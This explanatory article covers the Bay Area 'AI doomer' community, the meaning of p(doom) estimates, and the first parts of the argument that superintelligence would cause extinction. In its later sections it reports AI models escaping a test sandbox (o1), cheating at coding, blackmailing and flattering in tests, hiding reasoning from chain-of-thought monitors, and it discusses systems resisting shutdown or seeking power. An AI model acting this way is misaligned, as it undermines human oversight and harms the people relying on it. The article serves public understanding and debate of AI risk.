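# AI doomers and the Bay Area debate over whether AI will cause human extinction

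## Who are the people called doomers?

"AI doomer" is an informal name for someone who thinks there is a substantial chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Their opponents were the first to call them this. Doomers include computer scientists, forecasters, bloggers, philanthropists and many employees of AI companies, and an unusually large share of them live in or near Berkeley, California. Doomers disagree about how likely extinction is and what to do about it. Some want all development of advanced AI to stop, while others work at the companies developing it because they would rather build it themselves than leave it to someone less careful.

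The worry is older than any of these people. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines "to take control", and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The loop behind it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

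Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of it. The extinction arguments are mostly about superintelligence, but this is easy to miss because people use "AGI" so loosely. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), a hostile but well-informed essay, Ben Landau-Taylor notes that the term can mean anything from an effectively omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually doesn't make things up. Someone who expects AGI within three years may mean only software that can do most office jobs, which is a separate claim from predicting extinction.

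Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. In his September 2026 essay *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains why doomers think misalignment could be lethal. A sufficiently powerful misaligned system might kill people without hating them, either deliberately, because they stood in the way of some goal, or incidentally, as a road crew destroys an anthill.

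The debate also covers outcomes other than extinction. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI takeover is AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people die. If everyone lived on comfortably but never again had a say in anything, that would count as a takeover and arguably as an existential catastrophe, but not as extinction. People in the debate often quote their "p(doom)", meaning their probability of such a catastrophe, but they do not all have the same outcome in mind.

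### From a mailing list to the AI companies

The community began on the internet. In the 1990s transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, talked on an email list called Extropians. The memoir *my recollection of how this all got started*, on the website LessWrong, describes joining the list in the late 1990s, probably by way of nanobots or cryonics, and noticing a prolific contributor named Eliezer Yudkowsky. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was seventeen. Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technologies too far beyond what they already knew, and he ranked such technologies by "shock level". So he started a separate list, SL4, for the most shocking ones. Its first email was sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline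 of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Much of the discussion there was about whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and he eventually persuaded the memoirist, though he never persuaded some of the others.

That same year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's own account, the founders originally wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It spent years on the mathematics, but by 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that the research would succeed in time, and from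 2023 they put much of their effort into warning the public. MIRI now says that human extinction is the default outcome and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment.

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's difficulty finding people who could help with AI safety. The people on SL4 were willing, but the memoir's writer admits that they did not know how to think very well. Yudkowsky once grew so exasperated with the writer's attempts at probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. From November 2006 he blogged about human reasoning and its errors on Overcoming Bias, alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 his posts became the basis for LessWrong. The site's own *history of less wrong* says he wanted a lasting culture that would keep finding and training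 AI safety researchers while he returned to research himself. AI risk was therefore part of the rationalist community, the network that grew up around the site, from the start, though many readers came for the psychology or for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Fewer than half of the 558 users who answered a 2023 survey lived in the United States, but the organisations are in Berkeley, and people who want to do this work for a living tend to move there.

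Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, brought funding. The movement partly overlaps with the LessWrong community. About 22 percent of the LessWrong users who took a 2016 survey called themselves effective altruists. The movement's largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. By July 2022 it had given MIRI, one of its many grantees, more than $14.7 million, according to the effective altruists' own reference entry *machine intelligence research institute*.

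Some of the people and money behind the doomer movement also helped start the companies that doomers now fear. Landau-Taylor sets out the connections in most detail. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the London laboratory DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor calls the most important rationalist donor, was also an early investor in DeepMind. In 2015 Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Within months, both helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on the board. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing the danger of misaligned AI as a reason.

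A writer in Salon (2024) concludes from this that the loudest doomers are "disproportionately responsible" for launching the race they warn about, and Landau-Taylor agrees. He recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to build the thing faster. He writes that both thought it entirely plausible and neither seemed very interested. His account relies on his memory of a conversation twelve years earlier. The investments and the board seat are much stronger evidence, but they don't show how much later the same systems would have appeared otherwise, since university laboratories and Google were already making rapid progress with neural networks in 2012. I would say the doomers certainly helped create particular companies and probably sped up the field, though nobody has measured by how much.

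The history rules out one popular theory, that talk of extinction is a marketing device for AI companies. Goedecke, who has spent years on the fringes of this world and remains unconvinced by its conclusion, points out that its members had been explaining their beliefs and reasoning for more than two decades, much of that time when AGI was pure science fiction. Yudkowsky had nothing to sell in 2003. The argument is weaker for an executive who took up the theme recently and owns shares in an AI company, but the belief long predates those shares.

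### The Berkeley institutions

Lighthaven is a seven-building campus in Berkeley, formerly an inn, which Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, renovated and opened for events in 2023. According to a LessWrong entry by Lucie Philippon, it hosts LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers; Manifest, a conference about prediction markets; and MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. Outsiders can rent it too. Lightcone's *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings* listed prices of roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with a discount for projects that the hosts thought good for the world.

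The office block at 2150 Shattuck Avenue, in downtown Berkeley, is a more ordinary workplace, shared by researchers from three nonprofits. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, and is best known for estimating the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Redwood Research studies "control", which means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is misaligned. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts and scenarios. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He and several colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion.

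Another Berkeley group, AI Impacts, surveys AI researchers about what they expect from AI. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, told Andrew Marantz for his New Yorker article *OK DOOMER* that her job was "thinking about whether A.I. will destroy the world". Marantz found air purifiers and a stock of nonperishable food in her apartment.

### Four positions under one word

The people called doomers hold at least four different positions, but outsiders tend to treat them as a bloc, and insiders sometimes do too. Goedecke, for example, uses "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" more or less interchangeably for anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone.

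Some doomers think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The best-known are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who put this view into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They campaign because they think people could still decide not to build it. Fatalism, the view that extinction is inevitable and not worth resisting, is rare. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on the explanatory site AISafety.info, lists fatalism as a possible meaning of the word but says few people hold that view about AI.

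A larger number of people put the risk between 5 and 50 percent. For example, Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten years, though he called the risk from existing models low. People in this range think survival is at least as likely as catastrophe, and usually more likely, so "doomer" is an odd description of them. They are still alarmed, because a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is far higher than any regulator would accept from an aircraft or a power station.

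Many safety researchers don't estimate the probability of extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory could think the probability was 1 percent or 60 percent, or that nobody can estimate it. Researchers can also study whether models deceive their users or resist being switched off without having a settled view on extinction.

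Some activists want to halt AI development. PauseAI campaigns for this by petition and lobbying. Stop AI, which activists formed in Oakland in 2024, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members for doing so. MIRI's leaders also want development to stop. But people who want a halt don't necessarily expect extinction. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Someone could sign that out of concern for jobs or democracy. Many people who put the probability of extinction in double digits, meanwhile, think a halt is unachievable or unwise. Landau-Taylor describes a single coalition bent on slowing AI down and includes several Washington policy groups in it, but I think he overstates its unity. Much of what those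 groups ask for is disclosure by AI companies and money for safety research, which by their reasoning would be worth having even if it didn't slow AI down.

### The quarrel over the name

These people have not found a lasting name for their work. Yudkowsky first called the goal "Friendly AI", a term already in use on SL4. "Alignment" came more than a decade later and is usually credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of "value alignment". According to Landau-Taylor, the movement first called its work "AI safety", lost that name to people with smaller worries, such as biased algorithms and misinformation, then switched to "AI alignment" and lost that too. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", expecting that no one else would want to take it. No one else did, but hardly anyone on his own side adopted it either.

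This story is slightly oversimplified, because the term "AI safety" never fell out of use. Philippon's entry on Lighthaven still uses the phrase "the rationality and AI safety communities". But the complaint behind the story is reasonable. "AI safety" can now also mean stopping a chatbot from swearing, so people who fear extinction have to explain each time which kind they mean.

By 2008, people on peak oil forums were using "doomer" for those who expected industrial society to collapse. Opponents of the AI warnings later applied the word to the people giving them, many of whom find it insulting. Their better objection is that it treats an estimate, which should change with the evidence, as membership in a group. Yet some of them use the word too, and in Berkeley offices it is often shorthand for a cluster of views. The more polite critics reply that a movement spending tens of millions of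 dollars a year on politics will inevitably be given a name, and that its members are free to propose a different one.

People disagree about what "doomer" means, as well as whether it is polite. Some use it only for those who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 80 percent. Others apply it to anyone who thinks the risk deserves attention, which would include the heads of several AI companies. "AI pessimist" sounds kinder, but it would also cover Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two scholars who harshly criticize both the AI industry and the idea that its products will kill everyone.

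## What does a p(doom) figure state?

A cutoff such as 80 percent can separate doomers from everyone else only if people's percentages refer to the same thing, and often they don't. A p(doom) is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of five balls. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that the figure does not mean doom has happened in 20 percent of some set of past cases. Nor does it mean there is a 20 percent chance that we are already beyond saving, although the word "doom" suggests it.

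This makes a p(doom) unlike most everyday risk figures. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with a figure from John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before they turned six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums, but nobody can check a p(doom) that way. Whether such numbers deserve trust is a separate question from what people mean by them.

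### Where the term came from

The programmer Tim Tyler, who was not a doomer, seems to have been the first to use the term, in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. He wrote "p(DOOM)" again in 2010, in a comment arguing that Yudkowsky's institute had a financial motive to exaggerate the danger and that people who wanted to know the probability would do better to ask someone else. Readers voted that comment down to minus four. A LessWrong user who later searched for other early examples found none from before late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion with people from MIRI. Shah may have reinvented it, or people may have been using it in conversation since Tyler's comments.

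The term p(doom) spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and two of the most cited AI researchers alive, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. By that December, the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic" that was sweeping Silicon Valley. In 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to the Times's word "statistic" because nobody has measured anything.

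### What the speaker has to specify

A p(doom) figure is hard to interpret unless the speaker specifies the outcome, the time period, any conditions, and how much weight they gave other people's opinions.

Most of the confusion about p(doom) starts with which outcomes count as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential catastrophes. It classes a disaster that struck a tenth of the world's population as "catastrophic" but not existential, if people could eventually rebuild. Some people define doom more narrowly. One LessWrong writer has met people who think AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity but put their p(doom) at about zero, because they expect the AI to keep a few thousand humans alive for science.

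A commenter on Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines how two people can misunderstand each other's figures. Alice and Bob both think AI will almost certainly take power away from humanity, and neither expects it to kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and says 90 percent. Bob counts only death, says 5 percent, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will probably stay in charge, when he actually expects it to lose control and accepts that. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* recommends naming extinction and disempowerment separately, partly because preventing them may take different measures.

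The period can change the answer just as much. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the meanings he has come across, and adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2060s could answer almost zero to the shortest version and 50 percent to the longest without changing their mind. People also lose track of the period when they repeat a number. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was for "the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly, but a few lines later gives the date as 2030.

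Many people also give a p(doom) that is conditional, usually on someone building AGI or superintelligence. A person who doubts that anyone will build it can have a high conditional figure and a low overall one. The figure also depends, less obviously, on what people do about the danger. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's essay points out that the risk might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts, and that quoting a single number makes doom sound like a constant of physics. Low figures can mislead for the same reason. The pseudonymous founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai puts extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent, expecting that humanity will always find ways to intervene. Someone who thinks AI is harmless might give the same figure but oppose all of those interventions.

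A p(doom) figure may be an independent impression, which rests on the speaker's own reasoning, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's views into account. The all-things-considered estimate is usually better to act on, because other people may have noticed something the speaker missed. But averaging such estimates is a mistake, because it counts the same opinions several times. If ten researchers have each moved towards the opinions of the other nine, their answers will also show more agreement than their independent impressions would.

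One person can honestly give very different p(doom) figures, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a researcher gives an 80 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence this century and, if they do, a 25 percent chance of AI takeover. She thinks half of such takeovers would kill nearly everyone. For simplicity, she ignores the chance that anything weaker than superintelligence could take over.

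- Her probability of takeover if someone builds superintelligence is 25 percent.
- Her overall probability of takeover is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20 percent.
- Her overall probability that a takeover kills nearly everyone is half of that, or 10 percent.

She could truthfully give any of these as her p(doom). If a colleague also says "20 percent" but means the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, they will seem to agree even though their estimates of that outcome differ by a factor of two.

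### Christiano's breakdown and Hinton's two numbers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, posted separate guesses for separate outcomes in April 2023, after people misread some numbers he had given on a podcast. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces those guesses.

He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Of this, 15 points were for humans building AI systems that take over, and 7 were for humans building systems that don't take over but build smarter systems that eventually do.

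He estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. By "powerful" he meant able to make human labour obsolete, and by "most" he meant more than half. He attributed 11 of those 20 percentage points to an AI takeover and the other 9 to deaths without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war.

His largest figure, 46 percent, was for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It includes the 22 percent for takeover and the 9 percent for mass death from other causes. The remaining 15 points cover everything else that could go permanently wrong during very fast technological change, such as a lasting dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. The 22 and 20 percent figures can't be added because both include the 11 points for deadly takeovers.

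One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80 to 90 percent, was surprised that Christiano's figure was so close to his own. He had thought it was nearer 20 percent than 50. Christiano's post included both numbers, as answers to different questions. Six days later, a newspaper headline said Christiano saw a 50 percent chance that AI ends in "doom", which most readers would have taken to mean that everyone dies.

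Christiano asked people to treat his figures as having half a significant digit, and said he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 the next. His estimates assumed that people would make some effort at prevention. When a commenter asked about a world without such efforts, he said his 15 percent would become something like 50, and that if nobody ever tried to avoid takeover, the chance of it eventually happening would be perhaps 80 to 90 percent. He doubted that the idea of "no effort" was fully coherent. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* argued that the outcomes also left out some cases, such as an immortal dictator who used AI to rule for a thousand years and then fell, which would be neither a good future for humanity nor an irreversibly ruined one.

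Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is a clear example of someone whose independent impression differs from his all-things-considered estimate. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between zero and 100 percent, then settled on "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. In June 2024 he gave his independent impression, saying that he actually thought the existential threat was more than 50 percent but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His all-things-considered estimate was 10 to 20 percent, which he called plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

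Hinton's lower figure, 10 to 20 percent, is the one usually repeated, but the outcome it refers to has changed. In an interview that Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes, he gave it as the chance that "these things will take over". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports the same range as his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which is a stronger claim unless every takeover would kill everyone. Hinton repeated the range on CNN in August 2026 and, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), added that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

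### Ten people's figures

The table runs roughly from the lowest figure to the highest. "Old" marks anything from before 2025, since several of these people may have changed their minds as AI systems improved.

| Person | Figure | Date | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | April 2024 (old) | AI wiping out humanity, which he called less likely than an asteroid doing so | Press report |
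| "15", founder of 15.ai | under 1% | September 2026 | Human extinction because of AI by 2100, allowing for people's efforts to prevent it | Own post |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI killing all humans within ten years | Own post |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | about 12% | August 2025 | "Doom" in general; at least 9% for extinction by 2050 | Podcast, as a listener reported it |
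| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | AI takeover, going by his earlier wording; other people's views included | Interviews |
| Yoshua Bengio | about 20% | July 2023 (old) | AI turning out "catastrophic" | Interview |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly"; no period | Interview |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | April 2023 (old) | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | Own post |
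| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70–80% | April 2025 | "Doom", without a definition in the lists that repeat it | Podcast, secondhand |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Undated | "Doom", without a definition in press reports | Press report |

Several well-known p(doom) figures differ in date or meaning from the original statements. Lists date the estimate of 5 to 50 percent from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to May 2025, but he gave it to LessWrong in May 2011. The same lists give Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, a p(doom) of 10 to 90 percent. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon, so the range describes which views he found reasonable. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction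 and lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, but the phrase Amodei used to Axios, "really, really badly", could include many outcomes besides extinction. Lists usually give Yudkowsky's figure as more than 95 percent, without a date or a quotation.

Matching the definitions narrows some of the gaps. Christiano's overall figure of 46 percent is nearly four times Buterin's 12 percent. But Christiano gives a 20 percent chance that most humans die within a decade of powerful AI, and Buterin gives at least a 9 percent chance of human extinction by 2050. These estimates differ by roughly a factor of two, though the death of most people is still not the same event as extinction. The overall figures are further apart because most of the outcomes Christiano counts as doom leave the majority of people alive for at least ten years, while most of Buterin's are extinction by 2050.

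Different definitions can't explain the whole range of figures, however. Kokotajlo's figure is more than 7,000 times LeCun's. The two would still be far apart if they defined every term the same way, because they expect very different things from the technology.

### The case for dropping the term

King wants people who worry about AI to stop saying "p(doom)". He thinks the number distracts them from their underlying disagreements, which might be about whether today's kind of language model can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. He also thinks it is unpersuasive, because supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI built faster, reply that the number is made up, and the conversation turns into an argument about what probability means. He notes that campaigners got the world to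 take nuclear war and climate change seriously without asking the public to accept explicit personal probabilities.

He also complains that the term has become a shibboleth. He says that many people now quote a high p(doom) to show which group they belong to or to start a conversation, which makes people less honest about their numbers and lets opponents dismiss all "doomers" whenever one of them argues badly. He labels the essay "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and his evidence includes a half-remembered joke about effective altruists shunning people whose p(doom) is too low. His claim was probably more accurate in early 2024 than it is now. LeCun has since given a figure, and so has Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said about 15 percent. Quoting a number no longer shows that someone belongs to the group, though quoting a high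 one in Berkeley might still win approval.

A more recent LessWrong critic adds that a p(doom) figure doesn't show what the person giving it has learned. He imagines a born pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, hears about a promising alignment technique, and moves to 9 to 1. The pessimist's p(doom) is still 90 percent, but the news shifted his odds by a factor of 11 towards survival, and that shift is what another person could use. The same critic worries that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. A husband who tells his wife there is an 8 percent chance they will divorce may raise that chance, and a government that announces that its rivals will never slow down gives them a reason not to slow down.

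The most common defence of giving a p(doom) figure is that the alternatives are vaguer. "I'm worried about AI risk" could mean 1 percent or 90, whereas a listener who hears even a badly defined 50 percent knows that the speaker is alarmed. One commenter describes safety researchers whose cheerfulness in conversation leads people to take them for optimists. When asked how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might say of climate change. They have to be asked for their p(doom) before some of them reveal that they expect to die from AI. The critic answers that people take "40 percent" for a clear statement and never find out that they meant different things by it, whereas everyone recognises that "worried" is vague.

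Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his show Doom Debates for a p(doom), thinks the answer gives about one bit of information, which is whether the guest is somewhere between 10 and 90 percent or confident one way or the other. By his count, more than a third of his guests either give a figure outside that range or dispute the idea of a probability. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated on the show, Tegmark said more than 90 percent and Ball said less than 0.1 percent, and Shapira thinks this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. A gap that wide is useful to know about even before anyone defines "doom", but a listener comparing 10 percent with 25 percent has to ask what the speaker means by the word.

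## Why do some people think superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone?

Many people with the highest p(doom) figures rely on one argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is only about superintelligence built with roughly today's methods. They don't expect any existing system to wipe people out, and they avoid predicting when a dangerous one will arrive.

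They are very sure that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, according to Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. Soares sounded a little milder when he told Persuasion that everybody dying was "the most likely outcome".

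The argument has five premises:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training them, and nobody designs or fully understands the result.
2. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. The first failure allows no second attempt.

Being sure of all five claims is reason to expect extinction, but someone who finds each one only likely should be much less confident in that conclusion, because the doubts add up.

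### The older ideas underneath

The argument draws on two ideas that are older than language models. The first is the orthogonality thesis, named by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at physics and care only about making paper clips. Some philosophers suspect that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that killing everyone is wrong. Doomers reply that it might see this and not care, just as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it.

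Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals require the same intermediate steps. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to buy a football club both need money and need to stay alive. In a Philosophy Compass survey, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the AI version "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and review reasons to think that advanced systems might seek power and obtain it.

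In the 2000s Yudkowsky combined these ideas with Good's intelligence explosion. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, he pictured programmers writing an AI by hand, which would then rewrite itself very fast, warping whatever values they had given it beyond recognition. A related fear was that the programmers would ask for the wrong thing, as in Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paper clips. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* quotes Bostrom's warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence "because we might get it".

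Then companies built language models, which understand ordinary requests well. Nobody seriously expects a current chatbot to misunderstand a request for paper clips that badly. MIRI now separates outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem because it thinks developers don't yet have a reliable way to give a system any goal, even a badly chosen one.

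Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, finds it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same when the technology changed completely. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected AI to end up with alien values even though he assumed people would craft it. Now he and Soares expect alien values partly because nobody crafts it. Her complaint is a good reason to doubt that the two men change their minds readily. It doesn't refute their current argument, since people can reach a true conclusion through a bad argument and later find a better one.

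### 1. Companies grow AI systems

To build a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a mathematical structure and run an enormous amount of text through it. The model predicts each next word, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. After months of this, the model can write essays and software. The engineers understand the procedure, but nobody can read 500 billion numbers and work out how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its character.

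Few people in the field dispute this description. The usual objection is that researchers are learning to read the weights. The blog essay *On AI Doom* describes how researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude that corresponds to desperation. The pattern grew stronger when the model was failing at a programming task, and the model then became more likely to cheat. When the researchers weakened the pattern, the cheating stopped.

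Yudkowsky and Soares call such researchers heroes but answer that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. The desperation experiment counts somewhat against this answer, because the researchers did fix something, if only in a small way. MIRI also argues, more convincingly, that developers who penalise dangerous-looking thoughts during training may produce systems that hide them. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its new Astra model was better at sanitising its "chain of thought", the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of trouble.

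### 2. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe how a system behaves, without implying that it has feelings. They say that Stockfish, the strongest chess program, wants to win because it defends its queen, sets traps and changes its plans when an opponent interferes. They think training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to want things in this sense. One of their examples comes from a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. The server holding the secret that o1 was supposed to steal failed to start, which should have made the task impossible. The model found a way into the software running the test and started the server itself, with a command that also delivered the secret.

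In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly by analogy with evolution that AI would end up with the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people pass on their genes, and for most of human history a taste for sugar did. People then invented sweeteners with no calories. An observer who knew only what natural selection rewarded would hardly have predicted ice cream, let alone diet cola. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between what a company rewards and what its AI system pursues once the system has options it never had in training.

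Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think evolution is the wrong analogy. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and say their critics tell them it will destroy the world. They point out that evolution can act on behaviour only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so they think it is more like an upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano preferred a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders, like developers, choose what to select for. He thought humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient, at least up to present levels of human ability.

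The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a language model learns concepts like honesty and harmlessness from human writing before developers start shaping how it behaves. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them care about it as such. A system can understand a concept without caring about it, but developers can at least aim their training at a concept the system already has.

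Both sides cite the behavior of existing models as evidence. The book's online supplement lists AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered their users, or, in the case of xAI's Grok, praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, which suggests the models have human-like drives rather than alien ones. They add that such episodes are rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI every day. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it talked that way.

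Barnett and colleagues think that reply would also justify unreasonable suspicions. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because we trust the colleague from knowing what people who bring cookies are usually like, and nobody has such experience of machines smarter than themselves. But Carlsmith is right that people who treat the bad incidents as evidence should also take the good behaviour into account.

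An AI with human-like motives wouldn't necessarily be safe either. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues points out that a single human who became superintelligent would be very dangerous, probably for ordinary selfish reasons.

Carlsmith's main objection is that safety may not require getting a system's values right. He thinks it quite plausible that future systems will still have strange motives, but an image classifier can recognise cats in a slightly inhuman way and still be reliable enough to use. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and a system can firmly refuse to seize power without having a correct view of how the universe should look. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a better target for now than perfect values, but they expect developers to miss it as well. Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he still calls it "extremely dangerous"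 to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to reject power.

### 3. Almost any goal gives reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown

If a system is steering towards some outcome, a person who tries to switch it off is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. MIRI argues that the system needs no survival instinct to resist, only enough skill to work out that it can't finish the job while it is off. An attempt to change its goal is also an obstacle, since the new goal would interfere with the old one. Energy, money and computers are useful for nearly any goal, so the system would have reason to acquire them too.

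This reasoning is strongest for systems with ambitious long-term goals. A system that only wants to finish a spreadsheet has little to gain from taking over the electricity grid. *On AI Doom* suggests that even a superintelligence might want above all to do as it was told, since training rewards that throughout, and that people who expect it to rebel are imagining how they would feel in its place. MIRI answers that long, difficult projects require tenacity, so companies are trying hard to build systems that don't give up at the first obstacle. Carlsmith accepts part of this, but says a system with both rules and long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful strategy that its rules don't forbid.

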